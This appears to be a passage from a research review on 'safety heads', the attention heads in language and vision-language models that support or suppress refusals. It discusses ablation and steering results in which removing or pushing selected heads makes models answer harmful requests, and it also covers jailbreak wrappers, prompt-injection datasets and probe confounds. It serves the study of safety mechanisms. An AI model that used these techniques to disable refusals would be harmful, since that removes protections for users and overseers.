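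A greedy search like Sahara's can miss heads that can replace each other. If either of two heads is enough for a refusal, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets a high score and the search may never try removing both. Sahara is therefore best at finding heads that have no substitute.

### Two kinds of removal, two lists of heads

The results depend heavily on how a head is removed. Zhou and colleagues used two methods, flattening a head's attention and shrinking its output. The table shows how much each method raised the attack success rate, averaged over groups of one to five heads.

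| Model and dataset | Heads chosen for the dataset, flattened | Heads chosen for the dataset, shrunk | Heads chosen per query, flattened | Heads chosen per query, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Malicious Instruct | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2, JailbreakBench | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Vicuna, Malicious Instruct | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Vicuna, JailbreakBench | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

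In Llama 2, the heads identified as safety heads depended on whether researchers shrank each head's output or flattened its attention. The ten highest-scoring heads under the two methods had almost no overlap, even though the model, queries and score were the same.

In Zhou and colleagues' explanation, a safety head picks out the harmful part of a request, and an even average over all the words destroys that information. They suggest that shrinking the output has less effect because other parts of the model can make up for the loss.

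If flattening a head's attention makes refusals fail, the cause may be the unusual vector the head now adds, not the loss of its normal contribution. Flattening doesn't remove a head's output and can even increase it. Suppose a head normally puts 0.9 of its attention on a sink with a value of zero, and spreads the rest over nine tokens whose value vectors all have length 2 and point the same way. Its output has length 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. With flat attention, each of the ten tokens gets a weight of 0.1, so the output has length 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, nine times as large as before.

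On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 0.59 with the safety head flattened and 0.07 with it shrunk. The small effect of shrinking fits the second account well, but it also fits the first if other heads compensate more easily for a missing signal than for a misleading one. Replacing the head's output with its average over ordinary prompts would help distinguish the two accounts, because it would remove information about the request without adding an unfamiliar vector.

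Zhou and colleagues replaced the chat model's attention weights with those of the base model, from before safety training, and left everything else unchanged. The model refused harmful queries almost as reliably as before, so most of what attention contributes to refusals in this model seems to come from training on ordinary text. This is consistent with heads that extract the content of a request and pass it to other components, which then produce the refusal. Such heads could also be active on harmless requests.

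### Would a general head score just as high?

Ships uses only harmful queries. Ablating a head that the model needs to understand any request would shift the output on all of them, so that head would get a high score even if it had nothing to do with harm in particular.

Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 2 on five standard benchmarks of reading, inference, common sense and science (BoolQ, RTE, WinoGrande, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA). Removing safety heads lowered its scores only a little. Flattening the heads' attention typically left scores higher than pruning with SparseGPT or Wanda, two established methods for deleting unneeded weights. Replacing the safety head with the mean of all heads led to a similar conclusion.

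This makes it unlikely that the model had simply broken down, and it shows that these heads aren't indispensable for short questions with fixed options. They could still be general-purpose. A head may write a large vector on every input and still be dispensable on these tests, because other heads supply the same information or because the model scores the right option far above the others. Refusals may be easier to disrupt. The tests also require only a few words of output, and they don't measure how active the head was while the model answered.

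A more direct answer is to compute the same score on benign inputs. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* did this for vision-language models and excluded heads that ranked high on both harmful and ordinary questions. But its harmful inputs came from MM-SafetyBench, where the request typically refers to a phrase printed in the image and asks for a list of steps, while its benign inputs were short questions about photographs. A head for reading printed words or starting a list could therefore pass this filter without being harm-selective.

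### Removing heads from vision-language models

After this filtering, *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* removed the five highest-ranked heads from each model by flattening their attention. It then tested each model only on requests that the intact model had refused. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 59% of these requests and MiniGPT-v2-7B answered 67%. The average across all three models was 47%, which implies about 15% for Qwen-VL-7B.

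These numbers are hard to interpret because only refused requests were tested, so the attack success rate started at zero and could only rise. Refusals were also rare. In the study's main comparison, the intact LLaVA and MiniGPT models had attack success rates of 97.9% and 98.9% on MM-SafetyBench. The few requests they refused may have been borderline cases, where almost any change to the model would have ended the refusal. A comparison with five random heads would settle this, but the main results don't include one.

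Zheng and colleagues compared their selected heads with random ones. They removed 32 heads at a time by shrinking them, then measured the refusal rate on malicious prompts and the score on MM-Vet, which tests general ability. Removing the heads whose few-shot probes performed best cut refusals by 15% and left the MM-Vet score almost unchanged. Removing heads chosen with a hundred times as much training data reduced general ability more. Removing random heads did the most damage, causing a large drop in the MM-Vet score and answers unrelated to the question.

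The few-shot heads therefore seem to matter less for everyday answers than an average head does, which is good evidence that they are not simply the model's most important heads. The comparison is weaker evidence about refusals, because a model that gives irrelevant answers no longer produces meaningful refusals or compliance. A better control would have used random heads matched by layer, and few enough to leave the model intact.

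Zheng and colleagues also describe the refusal rate inconsistently. They present the 15% fall as proof that the heads act as "shields", but then say the refusal rate rises steadily as they remove more of them, which would mean that the heads suppress refusals. They also report a higher refusal rate after removing random heads, although irrelevant answers should rarely contain refusal phrases. Most likely, "reject rate" means attack success rate in the two places where they report a rise. If so, removing random heads also lowered the measured refusal rate.

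It's also unclear whether the 15% is a relative change or a difference in percentage points. Elsewhere in the study, LLaVA refuses 41.9% of malicious prompts. From that starting point, the refusal rate would fall to about 36% if the change is relative and about 27% if it is in percentage points.

A second experiment supports the view that removal weakens refusals, because it reports attack success directly. It used the adversarial images in ImgJP.

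| Selected heads removed | None | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 65.1% | 70.8% | 69.9% | 93.4% |
| MM-Vet score | 30.8 | 32.0 | 33.7 | 29.3 |

Removing 16 or 32 heads made only a modest difference, but removing 64 produced a large jump. Removing 64 heads lowered the MM-Vet score by only 1.5 points here, whereas it caused a significant drop in the first experiment. This experiment has no figures for random heads, so the jump could reflect the number of heads removed as much as the choice of heads. Both experiments suggest that these heads support refusal as a group, though the effect is modest until many are removed.

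### Pushing heads instead of removing them

Yin and colleagues instead changed the output of the attack-suppressed heads, the ones whose scores fall during successful jailbreaks, to steer Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B away from refusal. Llama-3-8B then answered nearly all of the requests it normally refuses, and Llama-2-7B answered more than four-fifths. When they made the same change to an equal number of random heads, the models answered about a tenth of the requests or fewer, and the results varied widely between random draws.

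This is a much bigger gap between selected and random heads than in most removal experiments, and example answers remained coherent. Unlike removal, pushing shows that a signal sent through these heads is enough to prevent a refusal, but not that refusals normally depend on them, because a researcher can send a signal through a head that would otherwise be inactive. The size of the push also varied from head to head, so the selected and random groups may not have been pushed equally hard. Yin and colleagues leave a full set of benchmarks for future work.

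They also suppressed the attack-strengthened heads during successful jailbreaks. The average strength of refusal-related activity in later heads fell by 18% in Llama-2-7B and 14% in Llama-3-8B. Because the models were already complying, the experiment could only measure internal activity. The result suggests that these heads help maintain a harm signal during an attack, but it does not show whether they ever cause a refusal.

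### Heads that work against refusal

Some heads have the opposite effect, and removing them makes a model refuse more. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found such heads in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe to predict from the model's internal state whether it would refuse, and applied it at every token. In models with weak safety training, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then fell sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning.

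The formula is the same for every request, yet the collapse happened on harmful requests and not on benign ones. Something must therefore have carried information about the request to those tokens, and attention heads are the natural suspects. Yin, Leong and colleagues took each head's contribution at that point, set the other heads in the layer to zero, and fed the result to the probe:

$$s_h = w \cdot \Delta x_h + b$$

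Here $\Delta x_h$ is what head *h* alone adds to the residual stream, and *w* and *b* are the probe's weights and offset. A small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the score. Removing 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Two of the models had rates between 19% and 38% without intervention.

A list of "safety heads" that ignores the direction of the effect could mix heads that support refusal with heads that suppress it. Ships has this weakness because the divergence it measures is positive whether removing a head makes refusal less or more likely. A developer would need to treat the two kinds in opposite ways.

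Yin, Leong and colleagues judged the answers with Llama Guard 4, a classifier that flags harmful content, so an incoherent answer counts as safe. General damage to the model would therefore make refusal-suppressing heads look important. Keyword matching, used in Zhou's and Zheng's experiments, usually counts an incoherent answer as unsafe, so the same damage would make refusal-supporting heads look important. To keep the output from collapsing, Yin, Leong and colleagues removed only a few heads and rescaled the remaining output. They tested the altered models only on harmful requests, so they could have missed an increase in refusals of harmless ones.

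### Why do the results differ so much?

Removing supposed safety heads can also have almost no effect. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) removed up to 20 heads chosen for their attention to the system prompt. This changed at most one refusal in each of three models, while removing 20 random heads changed none.

The difference from Zhou's results comes partly from how the heads were chosen. Ships ranks heads by the effect of removing them, so removing its top head has a large effect by design. A head that attends strongly to the system prompt may not contribute anything the model's output depends on.

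However, heads chosen by attention sometimes do matter. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) picked heads that attend strongly to an empty reasoning section, which signals that the model should answer without thinking first. Removing them weakened refusal more than removing random heads did, as measured by a probe's score rather than a count of refusals in finished answers. A refusal signal can shrink a good deal and still be strong enough for the model to refuse, so this result is compatible with Srivastava and Panda's.

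Measuring an internal signal is circular when the same signal was used to choose the heads. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) ranked heads by how far they write along a refusal direction common to two kinds of refusal. It then removed or patched the top five and compared the change in projection on that direction with the change for 20 random samples of heads. Using repeated samples is a strength because it shows how much the baseline varies. But removing a head chosen for writing along a direction will usually reduce the projection on it. Determining whether the model still refuses requires checking its answers.

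*SafeEvo* (2026), which studied circuits spread over a model's weight matrices instead of whole heads, shows how much random removal matters. It set the selected circuit to zero and, in a separate test, zeroed a random set with the same number of active parts in each matrix as the circuit.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Selected circuit removed | Random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals | 55.4% | 0.0% | 37.7% |
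| | Attack success | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusals | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% |
| | Attack success | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusals | 35.9% | 0.6% | 42.1% |
| | Attack success | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

In Qwen, removing the random set eliminated nearly two-thirds of the refusals and almost doubled the attack success rate. If this had been the only removal tested, the random set would have looked like a safety circuit. In Llama, random removal cut explicit refusals by about 18 percentage points but hardly changed attack success, so many of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers. Removing the selected circuit had a far larger effect than removing the random set in every model. But each random result comes from a single draw, and Yin and colleagues' wide margins for random heads suggest that another draw could give quite different results.

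Before any heads were removed, Llama 2 refused 96% of Zhou and colleagues' queries and Vicuna refused 73%. Removing the top-scoring head eliminated about 63% of Llama 2's refusals and 38% of Vicuna's. The gap between the models therefore remains after accounting for their starting rates, but it is smaller than the raw increases of 0.60 and 0.28 suggest. Their lists of safety heads overlap considerably because both models come from the same base, so the same heads can matter to different degrees after different training.

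Finally, other heads may compensate for the one removed. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds 0.7, and two heads each supply 0.8. Removing either head leaves 0.8, so the model still refuses, and it complies only when both are removed. Testing the heads one at a time would therefore make both appear irrelevant. In some models, later components also change their output when an earlier one is missing, which is called self-repair. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) proposes that developers encourage this kind of redundancy, which would make a null result from removing a few heads even harder to interpret.

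## Do these heads track harm, or something that accompanies it?

Harmful prompts usually differ from benign ones in more than harm. They tend to contain more alarming words, come from different datasets and lead to refusals. A head that responds to any of these differences will look harm-informative when probed. If the model's refusals depend on the same cue, the head may also look refusal-supporting when a researcher removes it.

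### Seven other explanations

Alarming words are the simplest alternative. A head that responds to the word "kill" separates questions about murder from questions about baking, but it responds just as strongly to a programmer who wants to kill a frozen program. Many datasets can't rule this out. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained classifiers on 14 public safety datasets using only the words in each text, and their AUCs ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. (The AUC is the probability that a random harmful example gets a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

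Prompts from different sources also differ in style. If the harmful requests come from chat logs and the benign ones from GPT-4, a head could separate them by their spelling mistakes. In Zheng and colleagues' probing experiment, for instance, the two sets came from different teams. A probe can give very different scores even to two sets of harmful requests. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, chose a threshold at which a probe caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set. At the same threshold, the probe caught only 19% to 34% of harmful prompts from another source, depending on the model.

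Format can also distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, for example when the harmful prompts ask for lists of steps and the benign ones are short questions. Tsatsos cites a study by Wang, Wei and others in which probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing and failed on new datasets.

Topic is harder to separate from harm, because some topics come up mostly in harmful requests. A head that responds to banknotes may do so whether the request comes from a counterfeiter or a coin collector. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) cites work by Schwarz in which the AUC of probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when the harmful and benign prompts were about the same topic.

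In vision-language models, a head may simply respond to printed words. If only the harmful images contain text, such a head will respond only to the harmful set, although it would respond just as much to a menu or a street sign. Using benign images with harmless captions, like those in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, ensures that both sets contain text.

Jailbreaks wrap a request in extra text, such as a role-play or a fictitious system upgrade, and a head may respond to this wrapping regardless of the request. Mishra and colleagues tested this with harmless requests in jailbreak wrapping, including a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science. A probe they had adjusted to tolerate alarming words flagged 59% of these requests, while the models refused only 4%.

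Finally, a head may respond to the model's upcoming refusal. Mishra and colleagues asked models for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused and Llama-3-8B answered. A detector that read activations just before the reply flagged the prompt in Gemma but not in Llama, matching their decisions. The same kind of detector, reading activations at the end of the request, flagged the prompt only in Llama, apparently in response to the word "murder".

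### Prompts that sound dangerous but are safe

Röttger and colleagues designed XSTest, the best-known test for alarming words, to find models that refuse too much. It has 250 safe prompts in ten categories, such as figurative language, historical events and words with two meanings. Another 200 prompts are unsafe and use the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and its unsafe counterpart is about killing a person. A head that responds only to the word "kill" would respond to both prompts in the same way.

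Tsatsos trained linear probes on XSTest using activations from four base models. Each probe read the activations of one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos tested each probe on a category held out of training, together with the matching unsafe prompts, so that memorising which uses of a word are safe would not help. The probes beat the best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, in every test group and every model. They are unlikely to be detecting a coming refusal, because base models have not been trained to refuse requests.

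Tsatsos then tested the probes on prompts from other sources. OR-Bench supplied 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but that its moderation process classified as safe, and Alpaca supplied 500 everyday instructions.

| Base model | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmful-sounding but benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
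| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | |

The probes outperformed the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest. On OR-Bench, they kept that full advantage only for the largest model, and it fell to between 0.03 and 0.11 for the other three. Evidently, the probes respond to something beyond individual words, but also to how dangerous a prompt sounds.

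The measured rate of false alarms depends heavily on the choice of benign prompts. The probes flagged at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions, so a researcher who used only those would have concluded that false alarms were rare. Yin and colleagues used benign prompts from Alpaca to classify heads, so some of their harm-responsive heads may respond to any request that sounds dangerous.

The figures of 29% to 42% depend on the probes' default threshold, which Tsatsos did not adjust for the new prompts. They also depend on labels from OR-Bench's own moderation, so some of the "benign" prompts may be harmful.

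### Pairs that differ only where it matters

A stricter test uses pairs of prompts that share almost all of their words. Wu and Wei built six datasets from such pairs, each with more than a million examples. For the dataset of harmful requests, they drew on 31 public collections and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrite each request as a real person might type it. Claude also wrote a harmless version of each request that kept as many of the words as possible. For example, one request asks which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless version asks about "stage money" notes instead. The median pair differs by seven words.

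Claude wrote both requests in each pair, so their style and format are much the same. Individual words can still reveal the label if they appear more often in harmful requests than in harmless ones, or the reverse. Wu and Wei had a program count such words during the writing, so that later pairs could use them in the opposite kind of request. Even so, "never" appeared in only the harmful request in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared in only the harmless one. Further editing reduced the difference to 7,377, or about 1.4% of all pairs.

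Wu and Wei rejected any pair whose harmless request contained a phrase such as "without getting caught", so those phrases can appear only in harmful requests and are another cue the heads could track instead of harm. An automatic check also flagged at least one label as doubtful in 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, and these pairs stayed in the dataset.

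Three more of the datasets concern harm. For jailbreaks, Wu and Wei put both requests of a pair in the same wrapper, so the wrapper doesn't indicate which one is harmful. For prompt injection, they hid both requests in the same email, web page or other data that an AI agent might read. Every example in these two datasets ends with the same refusal, so the wording of the reply doesn't indicate which request is harmful either.

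For policy violations, both examples contain the same content, and only the policy clause changes. A request for someone's credit card details appears once with a clause about privacy and once with a clause about violence, and the probe must identify which clause the content breaks. A head that responds only to how harmful the content is can't distinguish the two examples.

The table shows how many labelled examples a probe needed on Qwen2.5-7B. This probe reads every layer and scores each token.

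| Dataset | Labels for an AUC of 0.80 | Labels for an AUC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 96 | 920 |
| Prompt injection | 250 | 8,200 |
| Policy violation | 2,600 | 220,000 |
| Jailbreak | 5,000 | Not reached with a million |

On the 14 public datasets, the same kind of probe on the same model reached a median AUC of 0.90 with only 32 labels. Part of the gap may arise because the rewritten requests are subtler, but much of it probably comes from surface cues that make the public datasets easy. Zheng and colleagues selected their "safety heads" for high accuracy after very few examples. On a dataset with strong surface cues, that procedure may favour heads that pick up the cues.

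Larger models make harm easier to read. With a million labels, the probe's error on harmful requests, defined as 1 minus the AUC, roughly follows

$$E(N) = 0.054\,N^{-0.412}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives an error of about 0.07 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, and about 0.01 for the largest, with 72 billion. The leftover imbalances in single words look too small to produce an AUC near 0.99, so the probe probably relies mostly on what the words mean together.

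Tsatsos and Wu and Wei tested probes on the activations of whole layers, not single heads, and used only text prompts. Flaws in a dataset still matter when studying heads, because if a classifier can separate two sets of prompts by their words, so can a head that merely copies a few telling words to the last position. The AUCs don't apply to single heads, because a layer's activations combine the outputs of many heads and feed-forward networks. A probe that relies partly on alarming words may be combining the output of a head that responds to those words with that of another that responds to something closer to harm. To find out what a particular head does, a researcher has to run these comparisons on that head's output and include a text-only classifier trained on the same prompts.

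### Is it harm, or the coming refusal?

Matched pairs don't separate harm from refusal, because a chat model usually refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one. Separating them requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds for several chat models. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt. A few fixed tokens between these positions mark the end of the user's turn.

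At each position, they found one cluster of activations for harmful requests the model refused and another for harmless requests it answered. Then they checked which cluster each of the two unusual kinds of request was closer to.

| Request | At the end of the request | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

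Activations therefore clustered mainly by harmfulness at the end of the request, and mainly by the coming response at the end of the prompt. Zhao, Huang and colleagues subtracted the cluster averages to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1. *HARC* found a similar separation in five model families. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found that the two directions were only weakly similar in attacks spread over several messages.

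Adding either direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, so a refusal alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore reversed the meaning of the answer:

1. They took a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, and asked the model whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No".
2. Without any intervention, the model answered "No".
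3. When they added the harmfulness direction, the answer tended to change to "Certainly".
4. When they added the refusal direction, the answer generally stayed "No".

The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence, because a direction that only made refusals more likely should not produce an agreeable answer. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because the refusal direction could have kept the answer at "No" even if it also made the model represent the request as more harmful. In a discussion of the work, the researchers explain that this direction promotes words that mean refusal, and "No" is such a word.

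A detector called Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations at the end of the request with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. For harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, the detector reached 75% accuracy on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

Mishra and colleagues repeated and extended this work on 15 chat models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues had obtained some of their answered harmful requests by removing the fixed tokens at the end of the prompt, so that models would refuse less often. Mishra and colleagues question this method because, when they tried it, the models mostly became incoherent instead of complying. In Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as answered rose from 39 to 226, largely because replies that did not comply were counted as answers.

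Their own test of the two positions relies on disagreements between models. Take all the prompts that exactly one of two models, A and B, refuses. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUC with which A's detector score picks out the prompts that A refuses, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. Then compute

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If the scores in both models depend only on the prompt, and in the same way, then an AUC of 0.7 for predicting A's refusals implies an AUC of 0.3 for B's, because B answered exactly the prompts that A refused. The two AUCs sum to 1, so $\Pi$ is zero. If each score instead follows its own model's refusals, with AUCs of 0.8 and 0.75, $\Pi$ is 0.55.

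For Latent Guard, $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. The probability that the model's reply would begin with a refusal word, which measures little besides the model's decision, had a $\Pi$ of 0.45. These results support the main claim of Zhao, Huang and colleagues that activations at the end of the request depend little on whether the model is about to refuse.

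But a score that is independent of refusal can still depend on wording. Mishra and colleagues assembled harmful requests in milder or more persuasive language, along with harmless ones that sounded alarming or imitated jailbreaks. On this set, Latent Guard's median AUC at the end of the request was 0.62, while a classifier based on word counts reached 0.75. A linear probe on the model's activations reached 0.81, and a classifier that used a general-purpose summary of each sentence's meaning reached 0.79. The probe's clear advantage over that classifier was on harmful requests with a persuasive framing, where its AUC was 0.11 higher and it was ahead in all 15 models. This suggests that the activations contain some information about harm that simple text classifiers miss.

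Detectors worked better at the end of the prompt than at the end of the request. Mishra and colleagues set each detector to raise as many false alarms as the model's own refusals did. The refusals caught 32% of the harmful prompts, while Latent Guard caught 23% at the end of the request and 44% at the end of the prompt. Much of the gain came from prompts whose replies keyword matching had counted as answers. In an audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in unusual words. The detector was therefore largely picking up the model's inclination to refuse, which matters to anyone selecting heads at the end of the prompt.

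Zheng and colleagues selected their heads at the end of the prompt, so those heads might respond to a coming refusal. But LLaVA complied with the great majority of the harmful requests in their test, and the selected heads still separated most of those requests from benign ones. Outright refusal can't explain this separation, although the heads may track an inclination to refuse that was too weak to change the answer. Yin and colleagues scored heads at the end of the request, where a coming refusal should matter less. But they scored them along the refusal direction, which may miss much of the harm-related information in a head's output.

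### A crossed design for one image and request

Each of these experiments separates harm from only some of the alternatives. A **crossed design** separates several at once by varying them independently. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a head in a vision-language model responds to. The test uses a photograph of a locked bicycle and a request for help with removing the lock, and varies three properties:

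- **Intent.** The bicycle belongs to the user, who has lost the key, or to a neighbour, who doesn't know that the user is taking it.
- **Wording.** The user complains that the lock is "killing" them or that it is "bothering" them.
- **Place.** The sentence about the owner is in the typed request or on a note in the photograph. A neutral sentence fills the other place, so every photograph contains printed words.

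This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the request. Whether the model refuses is a fourth property, which the researcher can observe but not set, so there are 16 possible cases. The table shows seven of them, with invented activation scores from 0 to 10 for five heads. Each column is named after what the head responds to.

| Case | Harm | Alarming words | Owner named in the image | Coming refusal | Harm in typed text only |
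|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, neutral, text, answered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Benign, alarming, text, answered | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Benign, alarming, text, refused | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Harmful, neutral, text, answered | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Harmful, neutral, text, refused | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Harmful, neutral, image, answered | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, alarming, image, refused | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

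An uncontrolled experiment might compare only the top and bottom rows. Four of the heads would then look identical, with scores of 1 and 7, and the head that responds to typed harm would look irrelevant. The other rows distinguish all five heads. For example, harmless but alarming requests that the model answers raise the score only for the head that responds to alarming words.

Real heads may respond to several properties at once. A regression can estimate how much each one contributes:

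$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_H H + \beta_W W + \beta_I I + \beta_R R + \beta_{HI} H I$$

Here $s$ is the head's score. $H$, $W$, $I$ and $R$ are 1 if the request, respectively, is harmful, contains alarming words, names the owner in the image or is refused, and 0 otherwise. For the head that responds to harm anywhere, $\beta_0$ is 1, $\beta_H$ is 6 and the other coefficients are zero. The head that responds only to typed harm also has $\beta_H = 6$, but $\beta_{HI} = -6$ cancels the effect when the harmful sentence is in the image. A head that is active on everything yet separates harmful from benign requests might have $\beta_0 = 5$ and $\beta_H = 3$. It is harm-informative, but its baseline is too high for it to be harm-selective.

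Source, format and topic need no columns, because all eight versions share them. An attack template can be added as another property by putting the same wrapper around each version. But with only one request about a bicycle, the researcher can't tell whether a head tracks harm or just theft. The researcher would need to repeat the design with other kinds of harm, especially since Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that harmfulness directions may vary between risk categories.

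Refusal remains the hardest property to handle, because the model may refuse the requests that are slightly worse in some way the researcher did not record. The head would then score higher on refused requests even if it did not track refusal itself. Mishra and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing refused and answered requests only when the same share of other models refuses them. Among harmful prompts, this lowered the AUC of Latent Guard's score for identifying the model's refusals. The AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.59 at the end of the request, and from 0.90 to 0.76, still well above chance, at the end of the prompt. The same comparison works for a single head, since it requires only the other models' replies, not a matching head in each model.

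## Do the categories hold across models, datasets and modalities?

Researchers usually find "safety heads" in one model with one set of prompts. The label could carry over in three ways, each of which needs separate evidence. A related model, such as another chat model trained from the same base, might use the same head for the same job. An unrelated model might have a different head of the same kind. Or the head might keep its role in the original model when the prompts change, for instance when the harmful content is in an image instead of text.

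### What a head's number means

A head is identified by its layer and its number within that layer, but the number is arbitrary. The outputs of a layer's heads are added together, so swapping all the matrices of head 3 with those of head 17 leaves the model's behavior unchanged. A layer of 32 heads therefore has 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) equivalent numberings, or fewer if heads share keys and values, because the heads in a group must stay together. There is no reason to expect the same numbering in two models trained from different random starting weights, so finding an important head 17 in both is not evidence that the two heads do the same thing.

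Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so head 17 in a chat model is a modified copy of head 17 in its base model. Researchers can therefore compare heads by number among a base model and the models fine-tuned from it. Unrelated models have no such match between individual heads, but because layers act in a fixed order, researchers can still check whether two of these models have a certain kind of head at about the same depth.

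### Models with a common ancestor

Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B both come from the Llama 2 base model. Zhou and colleagues scored the heads in each with Ships, which measures how far removing a head changes a model's response to harmful queries. The ten heads with the highest dataset-level scores overlapped substantially between the two models, whether the researchers flattened the heads' attention or shrank their output. Two random sets of ten from 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average (10 × 10 / 1,024), so even two or three shared heads would be far more than expected by chance.

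The overlap is good evidence that the score identifies inherited heads. It's weaker evidence that those heads are specific to safety, because two descendants of one base model should also share the heads needed to process any kind of request, and Ships can give those heads high scores too.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the chat model's attention weights with the base model's, and the hybrid still refused harmful queries, which fits this account. But the swap replaced every head at once, so they would have to compute Ships scores for the hybrid to find out whether the same few heads matter there. The base model has had no refusal training, so a head can support refusal in the chat model while its near-identical original in the base model has no trained refusals to support.

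*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) compares related models in more detail. It studies guardrails, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. Developers usually make a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model, so researchers can compare each of its heads with the corresponding head in the original model.

Chen and colleagues placed an unsafe passage inside neutral Wikipedia text, for a total of 256 to 32,768 words. They measured how much each head attended to the unsafe passage from the last token, where a guardrail outputs its verdict. As a control, they ran the same inputs through the models the guardrails were trained from, because a few heads might dominate the attention to any passage in any transformer, even without safety training.

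The table shows results for the longest inputs. The rank correlation compares how the two models rank all their heads by attention to the unsafe passage, with 1 meaning an identical order. The next column gives the share of top heads that the two models have in common, calculated from the overlap that Chen and colleagues report. The last two columns give the share of all attention to the passage that comes from the top 5% of heads.

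| Guardrail | Rank correlation | Top heads in common | Top 5%, starting model | Top 5%, guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 0.75 | 23% | 20.0% | 33.7% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 0.96 | 63% | 30.6% | 44.5% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 0.88 | 63% | 31.3% | 51.2% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 0.88 | 53% | 27.9% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.82 | 57% | 30.9% | 38.8% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.79 | 17% | 25.9% | 38.9% |

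Chen and colleagues decided in advance that strong specificity would require a rank correlation below 0.7. None of the six guardrails met that standard, but all had more concentrated attention than the starting model, so the researchers call the result "partial specificity". They think guardrail training strengthens heads that already did something similar to finding unsafe text, rather than creating new heads for it.

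That description suits the two NemotronGuard models best. NemotronGuardV2 is a small set of weights added to an existing model, so we would expect close agreement. In LlamaGuard3 and YuFeng-XGuard, fewer than a quarter of the top heads match. The rank correlation can still be high in these models because it covers every head, including the many that attend little to the passage, while any label would go to the top heads. The gain in concentration also depends on length. At 256 words, it ranged from slightly below zero to 8.4 percentage points.

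The heads contribute to the guardrails' verdict. When Chen and colleagues increased these heads' attention to the unsafe passage, the guardrails' detection rate on long inputs rose by up to 6.4 percentage points from 47.8%. The same change to random heads lowered the rate slightly.

None of this shows that the heads are harm-selective, because every embedded passage in the head comparison was unsafe. A harmless request in the middle of an encyclopedia article would also stand out, and the same heads might attend to it just as strongly. "Specificity" here refers to guardrail training rather than to harm. The comparison model for the three Llama-based guardrails was an instruction-tuned chat model, not a raw base model, so their inherited heads could come partly from earlier safety training as well as from pre-training.

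### Unrelated models: the same effect from different jobs

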